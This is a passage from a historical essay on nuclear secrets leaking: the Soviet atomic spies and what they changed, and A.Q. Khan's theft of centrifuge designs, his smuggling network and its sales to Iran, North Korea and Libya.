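The leaks also did harm when they became public. News of the Canadian spy ring broke in February 1946, while Congress was working on its first atomic energy law. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the exposure of Alan Nunn May might have reduced the chance of agreement on international control. But the Soviet and American governments already had little trust in each other. Holloway found that between Hiroshima and June 1946, they discussed arrangements for negotiating but never what the bomb meant for their relations.

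The effect on Britain is easier to see. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed at Hyde Park in 1944 to continue atomic cooperation after the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 largely ended it. May had worked for the British, so his case helped the supporters of strict secrecy. His case was only one cause. Many in Congress already wanted to keep the bomb American, and few knew what Roosevelt had promised.

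Britain and Canada kept asking for a larger share, on the grounds that they had contributed to the wartime project and were helping to supply the uranium it needed to continue. Fleming's *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* describes a secret meeting about this between Truman and congressional leaders on 14 July 1949. Members of Congress were soon attacking the idea in public. The arrest of Fuchs, another member of the British team, strengthened the critics' argument the following February. Some cooperation survived. In September 1949 American officials told the British about the first signs of the Soviet test and asked them to take their own air samples.

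May had said he did not want atomic energy developed only in the United States, but his exposure made it harder for the United States to share the technology even with its allies.

### A Soviet bomb in 1949 or in 1952

Gordin declines to speculate about how history might have gone, but he admits that any claim about causes implies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. For example, anyone who thinks the leaks prevented a war must believe that one would have happened without them.

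If nobody had leaked and the first Soviet test had come in 1952, the communists would still have won in China, and Kim Il Sung would still have wanted to invade the South. Truman would have had no Soviet test to answer in the autumn of 1949, so he might have put off the hydrogen bomb and built atomic bombs more slowly. Stalin might have refused to approve the invasion until he had a bomb of his own. Or he might have approved it in 1950 for other reasons, and the United States would have fought China that winter with a stockpile of up to 300 atomic weapons and no nuclear rival.

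The spies' defenders need this last possibility to be likely. They must also show that American leaders would otherwise have used the bomb, or threatened to use it, with terrible results, and that a handful of Soviet bombs stopped them. If Stalin approved the invasion partly because of the Soviet bomb, the defenders must weigh any war the leaks prevented against the war the leaks helped to start, which killed more than two million people.

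Critics of the spies need to show that Stalin would have kept refusing without the bomb, and that a delay would have avoided the war or made it less destructive. They must also assume that the United States would have remained restrained while its arsenal grew to several hundred weapons. Lindorff says American planners wanted 400 bombs to destroy the Soviet Union, a number the United States passed in 1951. If the Soviet test had come in 1952, the Americans might have had their planned arsenal for a year or so while Moscow had no bomb. Without the Soviet test and the Korean War, though, the United States might have taken longer to build that arsenal.

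Critics and defenders of the leaks both assume that a very weak Soviet arsenal had a large effect. Critics think it encouraged Stalin to expect American hesitation, and defenders think it did make the Americans hesitate. The Americans sent troops to Korea within days of the invasion, ten months after the Soviet test, so the Soviet bomb did not deter them from entering the war and at most discouraged them from expanding it.

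### Hall's suggestion about China

Hall suggested that without the leak the United States might have dropped the bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s. The 1949 date is implausible, because the Chinese communists had almost won their civil war before Truman learned of the Soviet test. Until then he could have used the bomb against them without fear of nuclear retaliation, but he had not even sent an army.

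The leaks more plausibly made a difference in the winter of 1950, when Chinese troops had entered Korea and were driving the Americans back. On 30 November Truman told reporters that there had always been active consideration of using the bomb, but his administration took care to confine the fighting to Korea. An attack on China could have brought in the Soviet Union under the two countries' alliance of February 1950, and Soviet atomic bombs made that prospect more frightening.

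The Soviet bomb may therefore have given Truman one more reason for caution. But the alliance would have been a reason even without the bomb, because the Soviet army could have attacked western Europe. Truman had also held back over Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had a bomb. The leak could have made a difference only until about 1952, when the Soviet Union would probably have had its own bomb anyway. Hall may have helped to protect China during those two years, but the danger he had in mind arose mainly from the Korean War, which the Soviet bomb may have made more likely.

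## A.Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs taken for Pakistan

A.Q. Khan learned about uranium enrichment at a Dutch company in the early 1970s, went back to Pakistan at the end of 1975, and ran the plant that made the fissile material for its bomb. The atomic spies, by contrast, passed papers to Soviet officers and left Soviet engineers to make sense of them.

Khan was born in Bhopal, in British India, in 1936 and moved to Pakistan at sixteen. He studied engineering in Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate in metallurgy at Leuven, in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that developed gas centrifuges. Urenco's founders were also trying to escape a monopoly, as they wanted a supply of reactor fuel that did not depend on the United States, according to Rediff's *How Dr Strangelove stole the bomb*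 (1998).

### How a centrifuge plant works

Inside a centrifuge, a tube called the rotor spins a uranium gas at very high speed. The molecules that contain uranium-238 are slightly heavier and crowd towards the wall, which leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. The machine draws off these two portions separately. Because the molecules differ in weight by less than one per cent, a single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly. Engineers therefore pass the enriched gas from one group of machines to the next, in an arrangement called a cascade.

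Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 for every 138 of uranium-238. Bomb makers usually want at least 80 to 90 per cent uranium-235, and at 90 per cent the ratio is nine to one, more than 1,200 times higher. If each stage of the cascade multiplied the ratio by 1.2, reaching 90 per cent would take about 39 stages, because 1.2 to the power of 39 is a little over 1,200. Reactor fuel, at about 4 per cent, would need only about ten. Each centrifuge handles very little gas, so every stage needs many of them side by side. Rediff puts the size of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, at 10,000 centrifuges.

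The calculation also shows why Urenco's civilian technology was so sensitive. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, depending on how the operators connect them and how long they run them.

### What Khan took from Urenco

FDO had told the authorities that Khan would do metallurgical research and see only low-level information. But Albright writes in *Peddling Peril*, a book on nuclear smuggling, that Khan obtained detailed designs of two Dutch centrifuges and a German one, and learned about more advanced models. In the autumn of 1974, Khan spent 16 days translating German documents at Urenco's Dutch plant in Almelo, where he worked in a restricted building known as the "brain box". *The Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, adds that FDO let him take documents home, where his wife, who had no security clearance, helped to translate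 them.

The Dutch government has been reluctant to say that Khan took drawings. In a January 2006 debate in the Dutch lower house, Economics Minister Laurens Jan Brinkhorst said that Khan had probably taken no blueprints and had mostly reconstructed what he knew. Brinkhorst pointed out that Khan later had to ask former colleagues for details.

But Brinkhorst was answering members who blamed the Netherlands for Pakistan's bomb, and other evidence suggests otherwise. Albright reports that Khan carried whole packets of component drawings home. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a Dutch interior ministry inquiry into the state's treatment of Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO, records Veerman's statement that Khan asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at his house. Pakistan's first two centrifuge types, the P1 and P2, were copies of Dutch and German models. Khan probably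 did take drawings, though no court ever established this, and his later questions show that the set was incomplete.

### Why the supplier list mattered as much as the drawings

A centrifuge rotor has to withstand very high speeds, so making one requires special metals and very precise machining, and Pakistan had neither. Khan said in 2009 that the country could not even produce bicycle chains or sewing needles. He also wrote that if Pakistan had tried to make the components itself, the project would have been abandoned very early.

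Urenco bought many of its parts from outside firms, and Khan visited several of them for FDO, so he knew which company could make each part and what to ask for. Urenco had spent years finding materials that worked and workshops that could shape them, and a buyer with its list of suppliers could skip much of that search. In the Washington Examiner's *Q&A With A.Q. Khan* (2009), first published in the Swiss weekly Die Weltwoche, Khan said the suppliers, "being businessmen", were willing to sell whatever he needed.

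Pakistan began buying centrifuge components in August 1975, while Khan was still at FDO. Its early purchases included inverters, which control the electricity supply to the centrifuge motors, and 6,200 steel tubes. According to The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb*, hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries eventually supplied Pakistan. Export controls were weak, and many of the goods had ordinary industrial uses.

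In the 2006 debate, Brinkhorst said the government had blacked out names in its old report on Khan because the details of suppliers and components would together have made "a sort of shopping list". Although he doubted that Khan had taken any blueprints, he thought the suppliers' names were still too dangerous to publish after thirty years.

### How tacit knowledge travelled with Khan

Unlike Fuchs, Khan could inspect a part, compare it with the ones he had handled at FDO, and tell his staff what was wrong. Urenco had benefited in a similar way from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union captured at the end of the Second World War. Zippe worked on Soviet centrifuges, returned to the West in 1956 and helped the struggling European projects.

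But Khan was a metallurgist, and a centrifuge plant also needs people who understand electronics, vacuum systems and mass production. In January 1976 he asked Veerman to empty his filing cabinet at FDO and give the contents to Khan's wife, who had come back to the Netherlands to collect them. He also wanted the address of a colleague who knew how to mass-produce centrifuge parts. Veerman refused. In 1977 Khan wrote to him again to ask for photographs of secret items.

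Khan had more success with Henk Slebos, a Dutch friend from his student days who had worked for a Urenco supplier. Slijper (2007) writes in *Project Butter Factory* that Slebos first flew to Pakistan in late 1976 to help with technical problems and then supplied the programme for decades. Slebos said he agreed in principle with Pakistan having the bomb, but he also urged his former boss to join him and make a lot of money.

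### Khan's stated reasons

Khan traced his decision to two events. In 1971 the Pakistani army killed many civilians in East Pakistan while trying to suppress the autonomy movement there. India intervened, the army surrendered in December, and East Pakistan became Bangladesh. Khan watched from Europe. According to Albright, Western reports that portrayed his countrymen as murderers embittered him, and the defeat humiliated him.

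On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear device. That September, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help, arguing that the country's survival was at stake. Bhutto noted in the letter's margin that Khan seemed to be talking sense, and the two met in December.

The timing mostly fits Khan's account. The British file contains no sign that he joined FDO to spy, and the official Dutch investigation concluded that Pakistan was unlikely to have planted him. Some Urenco officials suspected that Pakistani officials had recruited him early in his time at FDO. A Urenco employee also found that Khan had made enquiries at German and Swiss suppliers in 1974, before he met Bhutto. But these enquiries could have followed India's test, so they do not show that he had other reasons.

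### Parity with India, the Western monopoly and personal standing

Of Khan's possible aims, parity with India has the best evidence, because he stated it in a letter before most of the known transfers. He wanted parity for his own country's sake. If Pakistan had tested a bomb in 1974 and India had not, he would certainly not have sent centrifuge designs to Delhi. He therefore fails the test of imagining the positions reversed more clearly than Hall does.

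Khan's admirers see no need to excuse the theft. A Pakistani commentator in Arab News admits it and says Pakistanis should be proud of it. The commentator also compares Khan's letter to Bhutto with the one Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, although Einstein did not take an employer's secrets to support his warning.

Khan's complaint about the West came later, in a letter to the German magazine Der Spiegel that Rediff dates to 1980. He attacked the "holier than thou attitudes of the Americans and the British". They had stockpiled warheads and carried out test explosions, he wrote, yet they treated Pakistan as satanic for starting a modest programme. In the 2009 interview he stood by an earlier claim that the world condemned him partly because he had broken the West's monopoly. Like Hall in 1944, he spoke of blackmail, saying that Pakistan's success had ended "their ability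 to blackmail us".

Khan may have felt this resentment in 1974, since events in 1971 had already turned him against the West. Bhutto's ambitions also went beyond the rivalry with India. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* quotes Bhutto as writing that there were Hindu, Jewish and Christian bombs and so there must be an Islamic one. But the parts of Khan's 1974 letter that Albright quotes are about India. By 1980 Western newspapers were calling Khan a spy, and accusing his accusers of hypocrisy was an obvious defence.

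The complaint about double standards is also a weak argument for balance. It supports Pakistan's right to do what other states had done, but it gives no reason to think the world would be safer if Pakistan did. The West did not have a monopoly in 1974 either, because the Soviet Union and China had both had the bomb for years. Khan was objecting to a small group of states that kept others out.

Personal standing probably mattered more to Khan as time went on. In 1974 he was an unknown engineer, though already confident enough to tell a colleague that he knew all the secrets of the centrifuge project and could build one himself. In 1981 Pakistan's president, General Zia, renamed the Kahuta laboratory after him. Langewiesche (2006) wrote in *The Point of No Return (Part 2)* that public acclaim close to idol worship had unbalanced Khan and made him hungry for more. This desire for acclaim helps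 explain his later career, including his sales to other states, better than it explains his original offer to Bhutto.

### Why the Dutch authorities did not stop him

Urenco's rules required the three partner governments to approve any foreigner who would see its secrets. FDO avoided this by estimating that Khan would see only less sensitive material. His supporters at FDO said he wanted to settle in the West, and the BVD, the Dutch security service, found nothing against him. Officials checked whether he could be trusted with classified papers but gave little thought to what Pakistan might want from them.

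Warnings accumulated in 1975. Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously to report a foreign colleague. In August, a Pakistani diplomat asked a manufacturer about an inverter designed specially for Urenco. That autumn, a French firm received an order apparently based on a particular Urenco report. In October, officials overheard Khan asking suppliers suspicious questions at a trade fair in Basel.

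A ministry official told Ruud Lubbers, then the economics minister, that he seemed to have found a spy. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work, and the BVD followed him but found no clear proof of espionage. Lubbers did not order an arrest. He later said he had seen Khan as a commercial threat to Urenco and had not been thinking about proliferation. Khan left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975, supposedly on holiday, and resigned by letter the next month. The Dutch government did not warn Britain or Germany.

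Lubbers also claimed in 2005 that American intelligence had wanted to let Khan go and follow him (Dawn, *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*). This is doubtful for 1975. The CIA's station chief in the Netherlands that year told Albright that he had not known Khan's name, and senior American officials learned of the centrifuge project only in 1978. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) places two American requests not to arrest Khan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which is more plausible. Lubbers may have confused the two periods, and he had good reason to want others to share the blame.

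FDO treated Veerman worse than it had treated Khan. According to a 1979 BVD record, Veerman said someone had advised him to burn Khan's last letter because it could endanger the firm if the police found it. FDO dismissed him in 1978, citing a lack of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that he had lost his job because of his warnings.

On 14 November 1983 an Amsterdam court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear energy, the charge was attempting to obtain secret information about centrifuges. Khan said the case rested on two letters he had written from Pakistan, so it did not cover what he had taken in 1975. Nuclear Monitor (2004) reports that an appeal court annulled the sentence in 1985 because it was unclear whether he had received the summons. Prosecutors decided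 in June 1986 not to prosecute him again. Pakistan would not have extradited him, but he kept visiting the Netherlands, at least three times with official permission.

### From the first enrichment to the tests of 1998

*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports the dates Khan gave on Pakistani television. He said Kahuta first enriched uranium on 6 April 1978 and reached 90 per cent enrichment by early 1983. He also said he wrote to General Zia on 10 December 1984 that a weapon was ready and that Pakistan could explode it at a week's notice. Khan was competing with Pakistan's atomic energy commission for the credit, so the last date may be too early.

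Even on these dates, Pakistan needed nine years to turn the designs into a weapon, but the official Dutch report of 1980 concluded that Khan had probably saved it considerable time in building a pilot plant. Without centrifuges, Pakistan might have had no way to make fissile material for many years, because France had cancelled the sale of a plutonium extraction plant in 1978 under American pressure.

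Khan was not Pakistan's only source of help. Physics Today's *Khan documents confirms Chinese help in nuclear weapon research* (2009) summarises his accounts of a 1982 flight from China that brought enough enriched uranium for two bombs, along with a bomb design. If his accounts are true, Pakistan could have built a couple of weapons without Kahuta, but not an arsenal.

Pakistan was at risk in the years before its bomb was ready. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Cite A. Q. Khan's Lead Role in Pakistani "Shopping Expeditions"* (2021) describes American officials discussing in the late 1970s whether another country might destroy Pakistan's nuclear plants, though none did. India tested nuclear devices again in May 1998, and Pakistan carried out its first tests on 28 May.

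### Whether parity with India brought stability

In a 2011 interview with Der Spiegel, which NDTV reported, Khan said that India and Pakistan had fought no war since 1971 because each could retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. But by his own dates Pakistan had no weapon until the end of 1984, so mutual nuclear deterrence could not have kept the peace for the first thirteen of those years. The two countries have also fought since then, most seriously in 1999.

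| Year | What set off the crisis | How far the fighting went |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani soldiers seized heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir | About two months of mountain warfare; India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Both armies massed at the border for months, but neither invaded |
| 2008 | Gunmen from Pakistan killed 166 people in Mumbai | India did not strike |
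| 2016 | Militants attacked an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir | Indian soldiers raided across the line |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir | India bombed a site inside Pakistan proper; Pakistan retaliated and shot down an Indian fighter |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Kashmir | Four days of air, missile and drone attacks in May, including strikes on air bases |

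Optimists, who reason as Waltz does, point out that the fighting stayed limited. In 1965, India responded to a Pakistani operation in Kashmir by sending its army across the international border towards Lahore. In 1999, it faced a similar provocation with a stronger army, but it fought uphill at great cost and did not widen the war. Pakistan eventually withdrew. India could not safely threaten Pakistan with another defeat like the one in 1971, and every later crisis also ended without an invasion. On this reading, even the exchange of May 2025 is evidence that deterrence works, because both governments stopped after four days.

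Pessimists, who share Sagan's worries, point first to the Kargil war, which happened only a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan's generals seem to have believed that the bomb would stop India from responding with full force. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. When both sides think a nuclear war is too dangerous to start, one of them may feel safer starting a small conventional war. India accuses Pakistan of using its nuclear weapons to deter retaliation while it supports militants, which Pakistan denies.

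The pessimists' case has grown stronger since 1999, because India has become willing to strike deeper. It stayed on its own side of the Line of Control at Kargil, bombed a single site in Pakistan proper in 2019, and in May 2025 hit several air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters. Each government may conclude from the last crisis that it can go a little further in the next. India also had an accident of the kind Sagan expected when it launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake in March 2022. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, but Pakistan might have interpreted it differently during a crisis.

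Both readings have to account for foreign pressure. President Clinton pressed Pakistan to withdraw from Kargil in July 1999, and President Trump announced the ceasefire of May 2025, though India denies that American mediation produced it. If foreign pressure helped end these crises, deterrence played a smaller part in ending them.

Little in the record supports Khan's fear of an Indian nuclear monopoly. India exploded one device in 1974, did not test again for 24 years, and probably had no usable weapons until the late 1980s, when it built them partly because of Pakistan's progress. It had won the 1971 war with conventional forces. The bomb mainly gave Pakistan protection against the larger Indian army. That protection mattered a great deal to Pakistan, but it also made limited attacks on India less risky, and both countries now face the possibility that a crisis set off by such an attack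 will turn nuclear.

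## The Khan network and the claim to be ending a nuclear monopoly

Khan could present his work for Pakistan as an answer to India's bomb, but that reason did not apply to his later sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He and some of his associates justified those sales with the broader complaint that a handful of powers had no right to keep nuclear weapons to themselves.

Khan's sales grew out of Pakistan's own purchases. In *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for the Norwegian defence research institute, Breivik and Toft (2007) report that in the mid-1980s Khan began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence officers apparently noticed the extra orders but could not explain them. Khan also had old centrifuges to dispose of as his laboratory at Kahuta adopted better ones.

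### Workshops, brokers and a hub in Dubai

Most Western countries controlled the export of complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not of the basic components. The network therefore divided the work among at least six workshops in Europe, Africa, Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Each workshop made only certain parts, and probably only a few people there knew what the parts were for. The workshops usually shipped the parts to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, a document in which the buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. Middlemen there repackaged the parts and sent them to the customer, who had to assemble the centrifuges.

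The chief organiser in Dubai was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman whom Khan treated like a son. Tahir's computer company was a front for shipments and payments. In December 2001 he signed a $13 million contract for 25,000 aluminium components with SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm. The Malaysian police concluded that SCOPE's employees thought they were making equipment for the gas industry. American officials reportedly doubted this. The police were in an awkward position because the son of Malaysia's prime minister owned SCOPE's parent company.

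Customers could also buy lists of suppliers, advice on smuggling and help fixing faulty centrifuges. The network thus sold some of the tacit knowledge that the atomic spies could not pass on. It sold centrifuge technology and, in at least one case, a weapon design, but the buyer still had to enrich the uranium and build the weapon. For this reason Fitzpatrick, who studied nuclear black markets, rejects the comparison with a nuclear "Wal-Mart".

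### The sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya

Iran was the first major customer. In 2007 it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, a copy of a handwritten one-page offer from 1987. The IAEA (2007) could not establish who had written it. According to Goldschmidt (2005), then a senior IAEA official, the offer included a dismantled sample centrifuge with drawings and specifications. In the 2007 report, as published by the Acronym Institute, Iran maintains that it received only drawings and some parts of two centrifuges, and says that its prime minister endorsed the purchase.

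It is uncertain how much Iran paid. According to the website openDemocracy, Iranian officials paid about 3 million dollars in a deal made in a Dubai hotel room in 1987. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran paid 3 million dollars for two containers of used centrifuges, which he helped to ship in 1994. Iran may have paid that sum twice, or one of these accounts may give the wrong date. Between 1994 and 1997 Iran also bought components for 500 more centrifuges and received drawings of the more advanced P2.

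The sales to North Korea are the hardest to document. Khan reportedly admitted in writing that he had supplied discarded centrifuges, drawings and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. A Pakistani official said North Korea ordered components between 1997 and 2000, and an American intelligence source said the orders were enough for about 2,000 centrifuges. Khan made up to 13 trips to North Korea in the 1990s. Pakistan was short of money and buying North Korean missiles in those years, so many analysts suspect that it paid in centrifuge technology. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, insisted that it had paid cash.

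Much more is known about Libya, because it later opened its programme to inspectors. The dates below come mainly from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008).

| Date | Dealings between Libya and the network |
|---|---|
| January 1984 | Khan offered centrifuge technology; Libya decided that it lacked the skilled people and industry |
| 1989–91 | Libya agreed to buy an older centrifuge design and received drawings and some components |
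| 1997 | Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and components for 200 more |
| September 2000 | Libya received two advanced centrifuges, then ordered 5,000 and later 10,000 |
| 2000–01 | Libya received about 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, after discussing 20 |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Libya received documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon |
| From December 2002 | Components for the advanced centrifuges arrived in large quantities |

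The American government valued the whole Libyan deal at 100 million dollars. The 10,000 centrifuges could have enriched enough uranium for about ten bombs a year, but Libya never received their rotating parts, which are among the hardest to make. Some of the equipment from the 1991 agreement never reached Libya and stayed in storage in Dubai after the United Nations imposed an embargo on the country. Iranian scientists later told inspectors that they had seen and received some of this equipment, which the network had apparently sold to Iran.

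Other governments turned Khan down. Documents found in Iraq in 1995 describe his offer to supply a bomb design and help with enrichment. The Iraqis apparently suspected an American trap. Pakistan and Iraq denied that the documents were authentic. Pakistani investigators reportedly found that the network had also approached Syria and Egypt.

### The seizure of the BBC China and Khan's confession

In October 2003 American intelligence followed a shipment from Malaysia to Dubai, where workers loaded it onto a German-owned freighter, the BBC China. Officials searched the ship in an Italian port. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*, the containers held thousands of centrifuge components for Libya. The searchers missed one crate, which Libya reported when the ship arrived.

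American and British officials were already pressing Libya to give up its secret weapons programmes, and the seizure gave them more leverage. On 19 December Libya announced that it would do so. It gave inspectors its weapon documents and named its suppliers. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, then telephoned Musharraf to warn him that Washington would go public within weeks.

Mishra (2006) describes a briefing on 1 February 2004 at which a senior Pakistani official told journalists that Khan had confessed. Three days later, Khan took full responsibility on television, said he had acted in good faith but with "errors of judgement", and denied that any government official had authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him within a day but kept him under house arrest. Pakistan refused to let foreign investigators question him, though it passed on written questions from the IAEA.

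In 2008 Khan retracted the confession, saying that he had not made it freely and that officials had handed him the text. He also said that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Neither version is reliable, because Khan needed a pardon when he confessed and had a motive to spread the blame when he retracted the confession four years later. A court in Islamabad ended his house arrest in February 2009, and he died in October 2021.

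Most of Khan's associates received light punishment or none. By early 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people, and the longest sentence was a little over seven years. Pakistan questioned about twenty people and prosecuted none of them.

### What Pakistan's army and governments knew

Khan was an insider who leaked his country's technology if his confession was true, but an official carrying out state policy if the generals approved the sales.

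Breivik and Toft find it implausible that the army knew nothing. It guarded the nuclear programme closely, yet Khan could use cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect his laboratory's imports or exports. Two American officials said that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, had spoken to them about nuclear cooperation with Iran. One of them, the former ambassador Robert Oakley, remembered Beg describing a bargain in which Iran would provide oil and conventional weapons. Beg called the other official's account a lie, but later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges to Iran.

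Khan's laboratory also advertised at an arms exhibition in Karachi in November 2000, where a reporter from the defence publisher Jane's collected a brochure of nuclear-related products. Staff at the laboratory's stand told him that the government had approved the export of everything on offer. Pakistani intelligence denied that the brochure was genuine, although the government had announced that it could export nuclear equipment.

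However, Khan had almost unlimited money and little supervision, so he could have hidden a good deal. Investigators found large sums in the personal accounts of several of his scientists, which suggests private dealing, though officials can also use private accounts for secret state business. Benazir Bhutto, who first became prime minister in 1988, said she had forbidden nuclear exports and that nobody had told her of any. Khan claimed two people close to her had pressed him to sell to Iran, but he also claimed army officers had approved the sales.

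Official approval of Khan's sales probably varied by customer. Pakistan wanted North Korea's missiles, and Beg admitted knowing something about the dealings with Iran. The case for official approval is weakest for Libya's large order, because most of the components came from other countries and Musharraf removed Khan from his laboratory in March 2001. However, the Arms Control Association cites a Malaysian police report that uranium hexafluoride went from Pakistan to Libya that year, and Khan could hardly have sent it without help.

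### Profit, solidarity and resentment

Khan said he had acted for the good of Pakistan and the Muslim world. He did resent the nuclear powers, and he said so long before he needed an excuse for the sales. From the late 1980s he and his staff published papers on how to build advanced centrifuges, revealing details that Western governments wanted to keep secret. He wrote in them that the purpose was "to pierce the clouds of the so-called secrecy". The papers also advertised what Pakistan could do, so they don't show that he was indifferent to money.

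Some associates made the same complaint. Daniel Geiges, an engineer in South Africa, admitted in a 2006 BBC documentary that he had helped build a small centrifuge plant for Libya. He was unrepentant, because he thought the United States had no business dictating which countries could have nuclear weapons.

Most analysts think money was the main motive. Khan acquired a hotel in Mali, a villa on the Caspian Sea and several luxury estates in Pakistan, far more than his official salary could have paid for. His claim of Muslim solidarity might explain the sales to Iran and Libya and the offers to other Muslim countries, but it doesn't explain why he helped North Korea, an officially atheist state.

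Khan's stated hostility to the nuclear powers could explain his sales to North Korea, but it could explain sales to almost any customer, so his choice of customers does not show whether he was sincere. The quality of what he sold is better evidence. Iran paid full price for old centrifuges, some of them defective and contaminated with uranium, and was unhappy about it. Libya thought the information it bought around 1991 was not worth the price. Someone whose main aim was to arm weaker countries would have tried harder to send them working machines.

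The BBC journalist Gordon Corera suggests another motive, that Khan wanted other countries' programmes to draw attention away from Pakistan's. The sales would then have served Pakistan, but they were risky because any customer that inspectors caught could name its supplier, as Iran and Libya eventually did.

Khan probably had mixed motives, since he could resent the nuclear powers and still get rich by defying them. But an insider who is paid for each transfer has a financial reason to believe the next one is justified.

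### Why the argument has no stopping point

Khan's argument would have been flawed even if he had taken no money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They qualify because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other country that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

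Khan's argument can be set out in a few lines.

1. A small group of states has no right to keep nuclear weapons to itself.
2. This country is outside the group.
3. It is therefore right to help this country get nuclear weapons.

Pakistan in 1975, Iran in 1987 and Libya in 1997 were all outside the group of states with nuclear weapons, as more than 180 countries are today. Each successful transfer adds one state to the group but leaves others outside it, so the argument for ending the monopoly applies again to the next customer, until every state has the bomb.

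Hall, by contrast, feared what one country might do if nobody could retaliate, and a second nuclear power removes that danger. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 1944 would have had no reason to help a third country.

A defender of Khan could limit the argument, for example to countries that face a nuclear-armed enemy. Pakistan would qualify, and North Korea might, because it faces the United States. Libya would have a much weaker case. But the threat alone would then justify the transfer, and the complaint about monopoly would add nothing. Khan also could not have enforced such a limit, because his customers could copy what he sold them. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was electronic and therefore easy to pass on.

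Khan's defenders can reply that the treaty encourages this reasoning. It uses a date to determine which countries may have nuclear weapons, and that date is unrelated to how responsibly a government behaves. The five permitted owners also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and more than half a century later all of them still have nuclear weapons. Their objections to borrowed technology are weak too, since Fitzpatrick writes that every country that has developed nuclear weapons had important help from technology obtained elsewhere. If the five cannot explain why the group should have stopped with them, it seems unfair to demand that outsiders say where it should stop.

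This is a strong criticism of the treaty, but it does little to justify the sales. The five recognised nuclear powers could also end the inequality by disarming, so unfairness alone does not favour spreading the bomb. Other countries give up nuclear weapons partly in return for the same promise from their neighbours. Pakistan never signed the treaty, so it broke no promise by building a bomb. But Iran and Libya had signed, and Khan was helping them deceive their neighbours as well as the great powers.

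### What the customers did with the technology

Libya got almost nothing for its money. It first tested a single centrifuge successfully in October 2000 and never completed a cascade. Fitzpatrick thought Libya could have had a bomb within several years without the exposure. That seems to overestimate Libyan engineering, because the IAEA found no sign that Libya had worked on the weapon documents and concluded that it could not have made the components. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader who had given up the programme. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

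Iran got much more use from its purchases, though slowly. It struggled to build centrifuges from the 1987 designs, but the later deliveries became the basis of its enrichment plant at Natanz, which an opposition group exposed in 2002. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent by June 2025. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Most of the enrichment work was already done, because in a cascade like the one described earlier, which takes natural uranium to 90 per cent in about 39 stages, the first 29 or so reach 60 per cent.

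That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran for twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants. They argued that Iran was too close to a weapon, although the IAEA had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme. Khan's technology had brought Iran close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies without giving it the means to deter them. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that nuclear sites were attacked again.

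It is still unclear what remains after the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared the day before the bombing began in 2025. In November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. They have also been unable to check the stockpile. Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed under American threats of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026).

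Of the three known customers, only North Korea has nuclear weapons, but it did not need Khan to get them. It already had a plutonium programme, and its first test, in October 2006, probably used plutonium. Khan's centrifuges gave it a second source of fissile material and contributed to the collapse of a 1994 agreement that had frozen its plutonium production. After American officials accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, it expelled inspectors and withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It denied the accusation for years, then in 2010 showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site.

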